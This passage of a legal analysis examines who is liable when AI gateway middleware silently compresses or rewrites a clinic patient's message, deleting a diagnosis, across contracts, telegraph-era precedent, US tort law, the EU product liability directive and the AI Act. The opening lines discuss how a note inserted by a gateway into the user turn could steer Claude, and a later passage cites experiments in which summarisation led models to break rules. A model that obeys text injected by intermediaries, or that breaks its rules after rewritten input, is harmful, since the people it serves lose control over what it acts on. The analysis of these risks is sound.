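A note from the gateway, such as "part of this message is missing, so check for medical conditions", would help. The constitution makes Claude wary of text in the user's turn that claims an operator's authority, but less wary when the text asks for more caution, so Claude would probably act on the note.

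Attributing text by position is a bad way to work out who wrote it when investigating an injury, though it is a reasonable rule for a model that has little else to go on. An investigator who read only the provider's logs would see a "user" asking a bare question about ibuprofen, and might conclude that the patient had forgotten to mention the kidney disease.

### Clauses that would close the gaps

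The clinic could ask the gateway vendor to add clauses like these:

1. The vendor will not add, delete or reword any part of a request except through a feature that the customer has switched on.
2. The vendor will report every such change in the response to that request, and will give 30 days' notice before it changes a default.
3. The vendor will keep a record of the original and effective versions of each altered request for an agreed period, and will give it to the customer within five working days of a reported injury.
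4. Once a year, and after any reported injury, the customer may test and inspect every component that can alter a request.
5. The vendor will impose the same duties on every supplier that handles requests, and will answer to the customer for any failure by those suppliers.
6. The ordinary liability cap will not apply to injuries caused by a change that the vendor failed to report.

The ban on unrequested changes would settle most of the argument in variant A, because the clinic would need to show only that it hadn't switched compression on, not that the compression was careless. The ban wouldn't help in variant B, where the clinic did switch compression on. Reports of individual changes might have shown the clinic what it was losing, particularly if they included the shortened text.

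Giving notice of changes is easy, and LiteLLM and LangWatch already do it for some changes. Keeping records is harder, because many customers want vendors to store as little patient data as possible. The clinic could keep the records itself, or it could agree with the vendor on a format that proves what the text was without the vendor storing a readable copy.

Existing audit rights don't cover prompt rewriting. OpenAI offers audit reports on security, but even a secure system can delete a diagnosis from a prompt. OpenRouter lets enterprise customers commission a yearly audit at their own expense, but only of how it handles personal data.

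OpenRouter's data agreement comes closer to what the clinic needs. Under it, the company must tell enterprise customers within 72 hours of learning of any accidental or unlawful "alteration" of personal data. That would fit variant C quite well. Compression that works as designed is harder to call accidental, though it might be unlawful if the customer never asked for it. The agreement also lists only the customer's employees and contractors as people whose data OpenRouter handles, and states that "No sensitive data is processed under the Agreement". The clinic would need to get both statements changed before relying on the agreement to cover its patients.

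The same agreement requires OpenRouter to have a written contract with each outside company that processes personal data for it, with protections substantially as strong as its own. A vendor could pass duties about the wording of requests down the chain in the same way. Many of the duties that companies now pass along are restrictions on the customer. OpenRouter, for example, makes customers responsible for ensuring that everyone who uses their accounts follows the model makers' rules.

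Clauses in the vendor's contract wouldn't bind the provider, so variant D needs separate clauses with the provider. The provider could promise to report any request it shortens on its own servers. The customer's indemnity could also exclude claims caused by the provider's own processing. Otherwise, the clinic might have to pay for the provider's defence against a claim that arose because the provider deleted a patient's words.

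Vendors would resist removing the cap far more than the other changes. A higher cap is a possible compromise, and OpenRouter already accepts a $500,000 cap for its indemnities and breaches of confidentiality. If the clinic's vendor accepted the same figure for unreported changes, the clinic would recover a quarter of its loss in variant A and bear the remaining $1.5 million. A single clinic might not get even that, but a hospital group or a purchasing body that buys for hundreds of clinics would have a better chance because the vendor would have much more business to lose.

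## Who pays when an altered request causes harm

The clinic's patient signed none of the contracts between the companies, so the liability caps in those contracts generally don't limit what the patient can claim. The patient can sue any company whose carelessness or defective product caused the injury. But no court appears to have ruled on a claim that an intermediary changed a prompt, so judges will have to reason from older disputes, the closest of which concern telegrams.

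### Garbled telegrams

In the English case of *Henkel v Pape* (1870), a buyer asked about the price of up to 50 rifles and later telegraphed an order for three. The telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three", and the seller shipped 50. The court held that the buyer had to pay for only three, because the clerk had authority only to send the order as the buyer gave it.

Maine's highest court reached the opposite result in *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co* in 1887. A lumber dealer telegraphed an offer of 800,000 laths at "two ten", meaning $2.10 per thousand, but the word "ten" was lost in transmission and the buyer accepted at $2.00. Emery wrote for the court that the dealer had to honour the lower price. He reasoned that either the dealer or the buyer had to bear the loss, and that it was fairer to put it on whoever had chosen the telegraph. The dealer could then recover the $80 difference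 from Western Union.

The receiver's protection had a limit. If something about a telegram suggested a mistake, the receiver might have to investigate before acting on it.

Western Union didn't try to explain the missing word, so the court presumed the company was at fault. The court also struck down a clause that limited the company's liability to the price of the telegram unless the sender paid extra to have it repeated back. Other courts enforced similar clauses. In 1894 the US Supreme Court did so against a wool dealer whose code word "bay" had arrived as "buy".

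In *Strong v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1910), the Idaho Supreme Court described the authorities as irreconcilable on whether a telegraph company was the sender's agent. The City of New York Municipal Court (1933) took the English view that it was not. In that case, a travel firm had quoted $1,080 a head, but the telegram said $1,008. The court held that the alteration alone was enough to suggest negligence, but the firm still lost because it had chosen to honour the lower price when nobody could have forced it to. Switzerland's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code* applies its ordinary rules on mistakes to a garbled offer, which can release the sender from the contract.

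Courts also disagreed about who could sue. Parsons, in *The Law Of Contracts*, describes an English ruling that the receiver of a telegram could not sue the company, because only the sender had a contract with it. Pennsylvania's highest court had already allowed such a claim in 1860, from a florist who had received an order for "two hundred bouquets" when the customer wanted "two hand bouquets". The operator had taken "hand" for part of a longer word and completed it, much as a prompt rewriter might alter a request.

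These precedents only partly fit the clinic's case. Most concern the price of goods, and a telegraph company promised to deliver the sender's exact words, whereas a gateway's customer may be paying to have the words changed. The reasoning in *Ayer* still seems useful. The clinic chose the gateway and the patient had no say, so between the two, the clinic should bear the loss and try to recover it from the vendor.

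### Protection for carriers that change nothing

Modern statutes protect companies that only carry messages. Under Article 4 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that transmits its customers' information isn't liable for that information if it doesn't initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the contents. Section 512(a) of US copyright law protects network operators from paying damages when customers send infringing material through their systems. One of its conditions is that the material passes through "without modification of its content".

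The EU act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, allow technical changes that preserve the integrity of the information. The operator of a gateway that only converts requests between providers' formats could argue that it meets this test, but the operator of one that deletes the mention of a patient's illness could not. A router might fail the test even if it leaves the text unchanged, because choosing which supplier gets the request looks very much like selecting the receiver.

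Neither statute is likely to decide the clinic's case. Section 512(a) covers only copyright claims. Article 4 covers liability for what a customer sends, such as a defamatory message, but the patient is complaining about the gateway's changes to a harmless one. Lawmakers wrote both statutes with communication networks in mind, and the statutes may not cover AI intermediaries. A company that loses the protection isn't automatically liable, since the patient would still have to prove a claim.

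A US vendor might rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over other people's content. Its definition of protected software includes tools that filter, digest or translate content, so a vendor doesn't automatically lose protection by editing text. But the vendor would be using the section to excuse its own deletion, which it probably doesn't cover.

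### Claims in the United States

Negligence is the most general claim. Under California's rule, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee cites, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person was also careless. The patient has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury.

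Under product liability law, the patient may not have to prove carelessness, but whatever caused the harm must be a product and must be defective. US courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The best-known recent ruling on an AI chatbot came in a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with the company's founders and Google.

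In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), heard in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the defendants argued that the app wasn't a product, and Google added that it hadn't made or distributed the app. The judge let most of the claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" in the app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

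A patient would also want to distinguish a complaint about the assistant's words, such as bad advice, from a complaint about the software's design, such as its deletion of diagnoses.

The judge also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. A component supplier can be liable if it took a substantial part in building its component into the product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that persuaded her, including that Google engineers had first built the underlying model, that Google had helped integrate its models into the app, and that it had given Character.AI access to its cloud infrastructure. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge as calling this a "considerable level of involvement".

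At that stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and they never went to trial. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. According to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026), the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The earlier ruling shows only that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive a motion to dismiss.

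A model provider that sells the same access to thousands of customers does much less for each of them than Google allegedly did for Character Technologies. The supplier of the clinic's compressor is easier to pursue on this theory, particularly if the supplier's engineers helped the vendor connect it. The patient could also argue that the compressor itself was defective.

The clinic is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the assistant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Daly, Allan and Low, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 for negligent misrepresentation, including interest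 and fees.

This was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, including American ones. Air Canada seems to have offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who designed it. A clinic that could prove its supplier had altered the question would have a stronger defense, although it would still have given its patient wrong information under its own name.

Laws against deceptive business practices offer another route. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) notes that Garcia's claim under Florida's law survived as well. A patient could argue that a chat box implies the assistant will read the whole message. However, Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so the patient couldn't use it to recover the hospital bill. Such a law might help the clinic more if a vendor had advertised "negligible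 accuracy loss" without good evidence.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46), in force since January 2026, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The vendor therefore couldn't defend itself on the grounds that a machine-learning model, rather than a person, deleted the clause about kidney disease.

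The statute defines AI broadly enough to cover a compressor like LLMLingua-2, which infers from its input what to keep. A simple rule that cuts messages from the middle probably falls outside the definition, but a company that wrote such a rule could hardly call it autonomous. It is less clear whether a gateway "modifies" the frontier model by editing a request, since only the model's input changes. This may not matter much, because a vendor that runs a compressor has used AI in any case.

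AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the injury, couldn't have foreseen it, or should share the blame with others. Nearly all the serious arguments in the clinic's case fall into these three groups.

### The clinic's case under US law

The table takes the patient's most natural target in variant A (the vendor's undisclosed default) and variant B (the clinic's own setting).

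| What the patient must show | Variant A, against the vendor | Variant B, against the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Plausible if the vendor knew it was selling to clinics. **Undecided** for AI gateways | Strong, because clinics owe their patients care. **Undecided** for a chat assistant's advice |
| Carelessness | An undisclosed default that the vendor never tested on medical messages | Compression of patients' messages without testing what it removed |
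| Causation | The full message would probably have produced a warning that the patient would have followed | The same |
| Injury | Kidney failure | Kidney failure |
| A defective product, if the patient claims strict liability | Gateway software that deletes diagnoses. **Undecided** whether hosted middleware is a product | Difficult, since clinics mostly provide services. **Undecided** for a clinic's own assistant |
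| Deception | The vendor's silence misled the clinic more directly than the patient. **Undecided** | The clinic implied that the assistant read everything. **Undecided** |

The patient would be wise to sue both the clinic and the vendor in either variant. In variant A, the clinic could otherwise blame a vendor that isn't part of the lawsuit. In variant B, the vendor may have sold a compressor that was unsafe at any setting. Suing the vendor also makes it easier to obtain its records.

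US states differ on who pays if one defendant can't. In California, each defendant found negligent can owe all the economic losses, such as hospital bills and lost wages, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury awards a patient $1.2 million for economic losses and $800,000 for pain and suffering, and finds the vendor 75% at fault and the clinic 25%. If the vendor is bankrupt and pays nothing, the clinic owes the $1.2 million plus a quarter of the $800,000, or $1.4 million in total. The patient doesn't get the other $600,000. This example leaves out California's special limits on medical claims.

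### The European Union's new product law

EU legislation has settled several points that remain open in the US. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if no one was careless. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products from before that date.

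Gateway software changes constantly, so the new law's start date could leave it unclear which law applies. A gateway that reached the market in 2025 would normally stay under the old law. If an update in 2027 substantially modified it, it would count as a new product and come under the new law. No court has decided how big a change to a gateway must be to count as substantial.

Member states had to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026. Those laws may not be stricter or looser than the directive except where the directive allows it. If a country is late, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but the country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

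#### Software, advice and components

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that a company runs on its own servers for customers. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the volunteers who write such software aren't liable under it, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product can be.

However, the European Union states in the recitals that information isn't a product. The companies' best argument is therefore that the patient followed bad advice. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective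 product.

The patient would argue that the newspaper only printed words, while the compressor deleted a diagnosis. The directive's recitals accept that software can cause damage "through its execution", and the deletion seems a fair example. The argument is weaker against the model provider, whose product only wrote an answer. No court has yet decided whether to treat an AI system's advice like the newspaper's words or like the execution of software.

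A component can be any physical or intangible item built into a product or connected to it, including a digital service the product needs to work. The clinic's assistant can't answer anything without the frontier model, so the model could count as a component, and so could the gateway and its compressor.

The maker of a finished product is liable for a defective component if the maker authorised or consented to connecting that component to the product. Making a connection technically possible isn't consent, so a provider that publishes an open interface hasn't consented to every gateway that uses it.

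#### Substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

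Switching on a documented compressor probably isn't a substantial modification of the gateway, because the vendor designed the gateway to be used that way, but it could be one of the assistant. If the clinic had bought a finished assistant from a software company and put a compressor in front of it without asking, the clinic might have become the assistant's manufacturer.

By contrast, a gateway that deletes a clause from a single request changes the model's input but leaves the model itself unchanged. The provider could still be asked whether its model was safe to use with gateways that shorten requests. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the one in question, and providers can expect people to use such gateways.

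#### Sharing the bill

If several companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from any of them. In the California example, a clinic liable under the directive would owe the whole $2 million. A company that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law (recourse). Contracts can't limit what the patient receives, but a liability cap agreed between two companies might still limit recourse.

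The directive also lets a very small software supplier and its customer agree that the customer won't seek recourse against the supplier. If the compressor came from a small start-up with such a clause in its contract, the vendor would have to pay the start-up's share, though the start-up would remain liable to the patient.

Patients have three years to sue, starting when they know or should know about the injury, the defect and the identity of a company that could be liable. This helps when the middleware is hidden, because the three years for suing the gateway vendor don't start until the patient knows or should know who the vendor is. The right to compensation normally expires after ten years, even if the patient hasn't identified the vendor by then.

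### The clinic's case under EU law

| Element | Variant A, against the vendor | Variant B, against the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| A product | The gateway is software, so it qualifies | The assistant is software. **Undecided** whether the clinic supplies it or only uses it to provide care |
| A manufacturer | The vendor developed the gateway | The clinic, if it had the assistant built or put its own name on it as the maker |
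| A defect | Patients can expect software not to delete their illnesses silently. **Undecided** | The same expectation applies to the assistant. **Undecided** |
| Damage | Personal injury | Personal injury |
| Causation | The patient must prove it, unless a presumption applies | The same |
| Likely defence | That the compressor's supplier was to blame, which doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient | That the patient received information, not a product. **Undecided** |

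The clinic may be liable in variant A as well, even though it knew nothing about the compression. If it counts as the assistant's manufacturer, it is liable for any defective component it chose to connect, and it chose to connect the gateway. Its ignorance would be a decent defence to a negligence claim, but not to this one. This is hard on the clinic, but it saves the patient from working out which company's software removed the words.

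The vendor is in a better position in variant B than in variant A. A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. A vendor that had warned the clinic not to compress patients' messages could argue that the clinic's settings made the assistant unsafe. This defence should fail if the compressor was likely to delete diagnoses at the vendor's recommended settings.

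Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence. This shouldn't help a vendor in late 2026, because researchers have published plenty of evidence that compression loses important details. A notice telling patients to check with a doctor wouldn't be enough either, because under the recitals a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

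### Proving that the deletion caused the injury

American courts usually require the plaintiff to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's act. The patient has to show that if the full message had reached the model, it would have warned about kidney disease, the patient would have followed the warning, and avoiding ibuprofen would have prevented the kidney failure.

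No one can know for certain what the model would have written, but the tests described earlier can help. If p and p′ are again the shares of answers that warn about kidneys, for the full and the shortened message, a cautious estimate is:

chance that the deletion removed the warning = (p − p′) ÷ (1 − p′)

The denominator is the share of shortened messages that get no warning, and the numerator is the extra share that get none because of the deletion. The estimate is cautious because it assumes that whenever the full message would have gotten no warning, the shortened one would have gotten none either.

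If 95% of answers lack the warning with the deletion and 5% lack it without the deletion, the chance that the deletion caused a missing warning is 90 ÷ 95, or about 95%. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the chance is 20 ÷ 60, or 33%, and the claim probably fails even though the compressor made the assistant worse. The chance exceeds 50% when the deletion more than doubles the share of answers without a warning. American courts have used a similar doubling rule in cases about toxic chemicals. None has applied it to a language model, and some judges dislike using averages to decide what happened to one person.

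The patient's own behaviour can reduce the figure further. Suppose p is 80% and p′ is 40%, so there is a 67% chance that the deletion removed the warning. If there was a 70% chance that the patient would have followed the warning, the combined chance is about 47%, just short of what the patient needs. Courts in some US states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which would decide this example in the patient's favour.

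Several changes to one request create a different problem. Maria Lopez's gateway deleted the mention of her kidney disease and added an instruction to answer in two sentences. If either change alone would have suppressed the warning, the company behind each change could say that its change made no difference because the other would have caused the harm anyway. American courts can treat both acts as causes when either would have been enough to cause the harm.

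European patients may have an easier task. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, which often requires a high degree of probability. But if a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that the defect was a likely cause of the harm. The court must then presume that the defect caused it, and the company has to prove otherwise. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of complexity, and patients don't have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from the presumption.

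### When nobody kept the effective request

In the telegraph cases, the receiver had a paper copy of the altered message, and the New York court inferred negligence by comparing it with the sender's original. A patient may have only the original prompt on a screen and an answer that ignores half of it. The middleware vendor can suggest that the model received the full prompt but did not account for the kidney disease, while the model provider can suggest that the middleware removed it. If the patient has to prove which happened, not having the text the model received may be enough to lose the case.

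American law does little to help the patient if the vendor never stored the text. Federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but they can tell a jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A vendor that switched off text logging from the start, for privacy reasons, hasn't destroyed anything. The approach in *Ayer* would help the patient more, since the court presumed fault when the company had no explanation, but that court already knew that the message had changed.

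Under the EU directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to make a defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A vendor that withheld the effective request would therefore damage its own case. The rule applies only to evidence that the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by people outside the lawsuit to national law. A patient who sued only the clinic might not be able to use the directive to get the vendor's records.

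This presumption probably wouldn't apply to a vendor that kept no records, because it would have nothing to disclose. A different presumption would apply if safety law had required the product to keep logs and it couldn't. Otherwise, the patient could use the rule for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, and argue that the missing text causes the difficulty. No court has decided whether a company's choice not to keep records counts as such a difficulty.

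The text may also be recoverable. A compressor that scores words in a fixed way should make the same deletions if someone runs the original message through the same version at the same settings. The European Union intends disclosure to include documents that a defendant must compile from material it already has, so a court could reasonably order the vendor to produce its version history and configuration. Billing records might help, because a charge for fewer tokens than the patient wrote would show that the model did not receive the whole message.

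## Which regulations reach the intermediary

Unlike contracts and lawsuits, which mostly matter after someone has been hurt, regulation can require a company to test its product, keep records or warn people beforehand. Whether these duties fall on the gateway vendor depends on how each law describes the companies it covers, and lawmakers rarely seem to have considered companies that only rewrite prompts. In December 2026, the EU's data protection rules, which are older than any of the AI laws, applied most directly to such companies.

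### Roles in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns companies duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "provider" as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, which is broader than the AI industry's use of the term. The company that runs the frontier model is the provider of a general-purpose model. A clinic that commissioned its own assistant is the provider of an AI system, even though another company made the model inside it. RTR, an Austrian regulator, gives the same reading.

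A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. The clinic is a deployer, and it is also a provider unless it bought a finished assistant that carries another company's name. The patient is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The AI Act's definitions don't include a separate role for a gateway. The vendor may be a supplier of components to the assistant's provider. It may also be the provider of an AI system, because the Act's definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate content or decisions. As with California's AB 316, the definition probably covers a compressor that has learned what to delete but not one that follows a fixed rule, so the simpler tool is less regulated. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers providers established outside the EU that sell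 into it.

Being a provider brings few duties by itself, though. For an ordinary AI system, the main general duty is to support staff in learning about AI, and the EU weakened that duty in 2026.

### Whether the assistant is high-risk

The heavier duties, including risk management, accuracy and logging, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include sorting emergency patients but not answering questions about painkillers. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a safety law listed in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. Those laws include the one on medical devices.

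If a maker intends its software to inform treatment decisions, the software usually needs that assessment. An assistant that the clinic offers for advice on medicines is therefore probably high-risk, while one it offers only for booking appointments is probably not, even if patients ask it about ibuprofen. The classification depends on the purpose stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

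The compressor might itself be high-risk. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude AI that only improves performance or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A supplier could answer that it never intended its compressor for medical products, or that deleting words is the compressor's purpose and so isn't a failure. If the compressor is sold as part of the assistant under the assistant maker's name, the Act treats that maker as the compressor's provider, and the duty falls on the maker.

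The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, with fines; people must be told when they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | End of the extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
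| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products in Annex I, such as medical devices |

If the patient's accident happened today, none of the high-risk rules would apply. They might not apply in late 2028 either, because an assistant already in service on 2 August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. One intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. The Commission can also limit the Act's duties where medical device law already gives patients equal protection, and it has until August 2027 to specify where.

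### Becoming a provider by changing a system

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company can take on a provider's duties for an AI system it didn't build. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

The last of these can happen through prompts alone. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that wraps a general chatbot in a prompt template for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even though the company hasn't changed the chatbot's code. A gateway that adds a polite greeting to every customer's prompts uses the same technique but doesn't take on the duties of a high-risk provider.

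A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. Schnurr proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including reconfigured input filters and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. If adopted, this proposal would bring some of what gateways do within the rule.

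Suppose the clinic bought a finished high-risk assistant whose maker had it assessed with patients' messages reaching the model intact. The clinic could become the assistant's provider if it switches on the compressor (variant B), and the vendor could become the provider if it makes the change by altering a default (variant A). This is probably the most direct way that rewriting prompts could lead to a full set of duties under the Act.

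The vendor has two decent replies. It could argue that if compression was on from the first day, nothing changed after the assistant went into service, and the original provider should have tested it. It could also argue that shortening a message changes only the assistant's input, not the assistant itself, because the Act defines input data as whatever a system receives and bases its output on. This second argument seems weak for a compressor inside the product but stronger for a browser extension that the patient installed.

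Updates are a harder case. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system's risk scores feed several others. The maker of the scoring system recalibrates it within an approved plan, so the update isn't a substantial modification, but the other systems now receive scores outside the range their makers tested. Similarly, a supplier could improve its compressor and make the assistant worse without anyone modifying the assistant. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems address connected systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so regulators at least recognize that testing each part separately isn't enough.

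### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also covers suppliers that do not become providers themselves. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can meet its own duties. An agreement for a compressor should at least cover how often it deletes medical facts, because the assistant's provider can't judge the assistant's accuracy without that information.

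Amendments in 2026 extended this duty to cooperate to the makers of general-purpose models and introduced penalties for breaches. In April, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported a provisional agreement on both changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

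Article 25's duty to help does not cover free and open-source tools unless they are general-purpose models. A clinic that runs LiteLLM's free version therefore can't use the article to demand help from LiteLLM's developers, though it can read the code.

The bigger gap is further along the chain, where the clinic has no contract with the compressor's supplier. A companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), points out that a company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and that the supplier may not know its product is part of a high-risk system. It recommends limiting the duty to companies that have a direct contract with each other about that system. Each supplier would then get what it needs from its own suppliers.

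That is workable, and probably more realistic than expecting a clinic to trace everyone in the chain. But Schnurr accepts that the Act contains almost nothing about those earlier links, so the information would depend on private contracts. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or have knowingly accepted them. A compressor's supplier could then avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms, as long as it didn't advertise to hospitals. CERRE, the think tank that published both papers, received support or input for the project from members including Microsoft, which sells a gateway. CERRE says the views are the author's own, but his recommendation would suit companies that sell gateways.

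Schnurr offers a useful test of what a supplier must disclose. The more the supplier's component affects the system's risks, the more information the provider may ask for. A compressor that can delete a diagnosis from a prompt affects those risks a great deal, so the provider may ask its supplier for a lot of information.

### Logs and notices

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the general rule doesn't require them to contain both the patient's original message and the version the model received. A log that recorded only the time of each request and the model used might comply but would be nearly useless for investigating the accident.

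The duty on input data fits variant B better. A deployer that controls the input data of a high-risk system must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A clinic that chooses to compress patients' messages controls that data, and a question about ibuprofen that omits the patient's kidney disease is a poor basis for medical advice.

Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be informed when they are interacting with AI (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). The law firm Covington notes that the draft guidelines put the design duties on the system's provider. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). A clinic can comply by telling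 the patient that the assistant is an AI, without disclosing that middleware shortened the patient's question.

A less obvious rule comes closer to covering the intermediary. It requires providers of systems that generate text to mark that text as artificially generated, in a form that software can read. Standard editing is exempt, as are changes that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. A rewriter that turns a patient's message into a new summary could fall outside those exemptions and have to mark the summary. This may stretch the rule, since lawmakers were thinking of fake articles and images, not text that only another model reads. The mark would show only that a machine wrote the summary, not that the summary left out the kidney disease.

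### The one-third test

The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation about their capabilities, limits and technical requirements. In variant D, the clinic could argue that this documentation should have mentioned that the provider shortens long inputs.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider of a general-purpose model too. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines says that this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

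share = computing power used to train the modification ÷ computing power used to train the original model

For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. According to the law firm Freshfields, if the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose "systemic risks" and a third of 10²³ for others.

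Rewriting prompts doesn't train the frontier model, so the share is zero however much the rewriting changes the answers. Training the compressor doesn't count either, because it doesn't change the frontier model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Computing power is a poor measure of how a change affects a model's behaviour. In Chen's experiments, summarising a conversation was enough to make models break rules, without any training. The test still makes sense for its purpose, which is to decide who must document a model, because someone who edits prompts has no training data to describe. A company below the threshold may still have duties as the provider of an AI system or as a supplier.

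### American laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

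The full duties apply only to frontier developers that earn more than $500 million a year. Salesforce earns far more than that, but masking names in prompts doesn't make it a frontier developer. California counts computing power used for fine-tuning, so a company that retrains another developer's model might qualify as a frontier developer, but one that only edits the model's input almost certainly doesn't.

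New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue threshold. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is similar, but adds yearly independent audits from 2028. All three laws are aimed at large frontier developers, so they would not normally cover a gateway vendor, a compressor start-up or a clinic.

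Even the model provider's duties under these laws have little to do with the patient. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One patient's kidney failure falls far below that threshold, even in variant D, where the provider itself deleted the words.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments and doesn't fill the gap. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments cover only these six companies, which don't include Microsoft. An auditor could help with variant D by asking a signatory what it does to requests on its own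 servers, but would have no right to inspect an independent gateway without its owner's consent.

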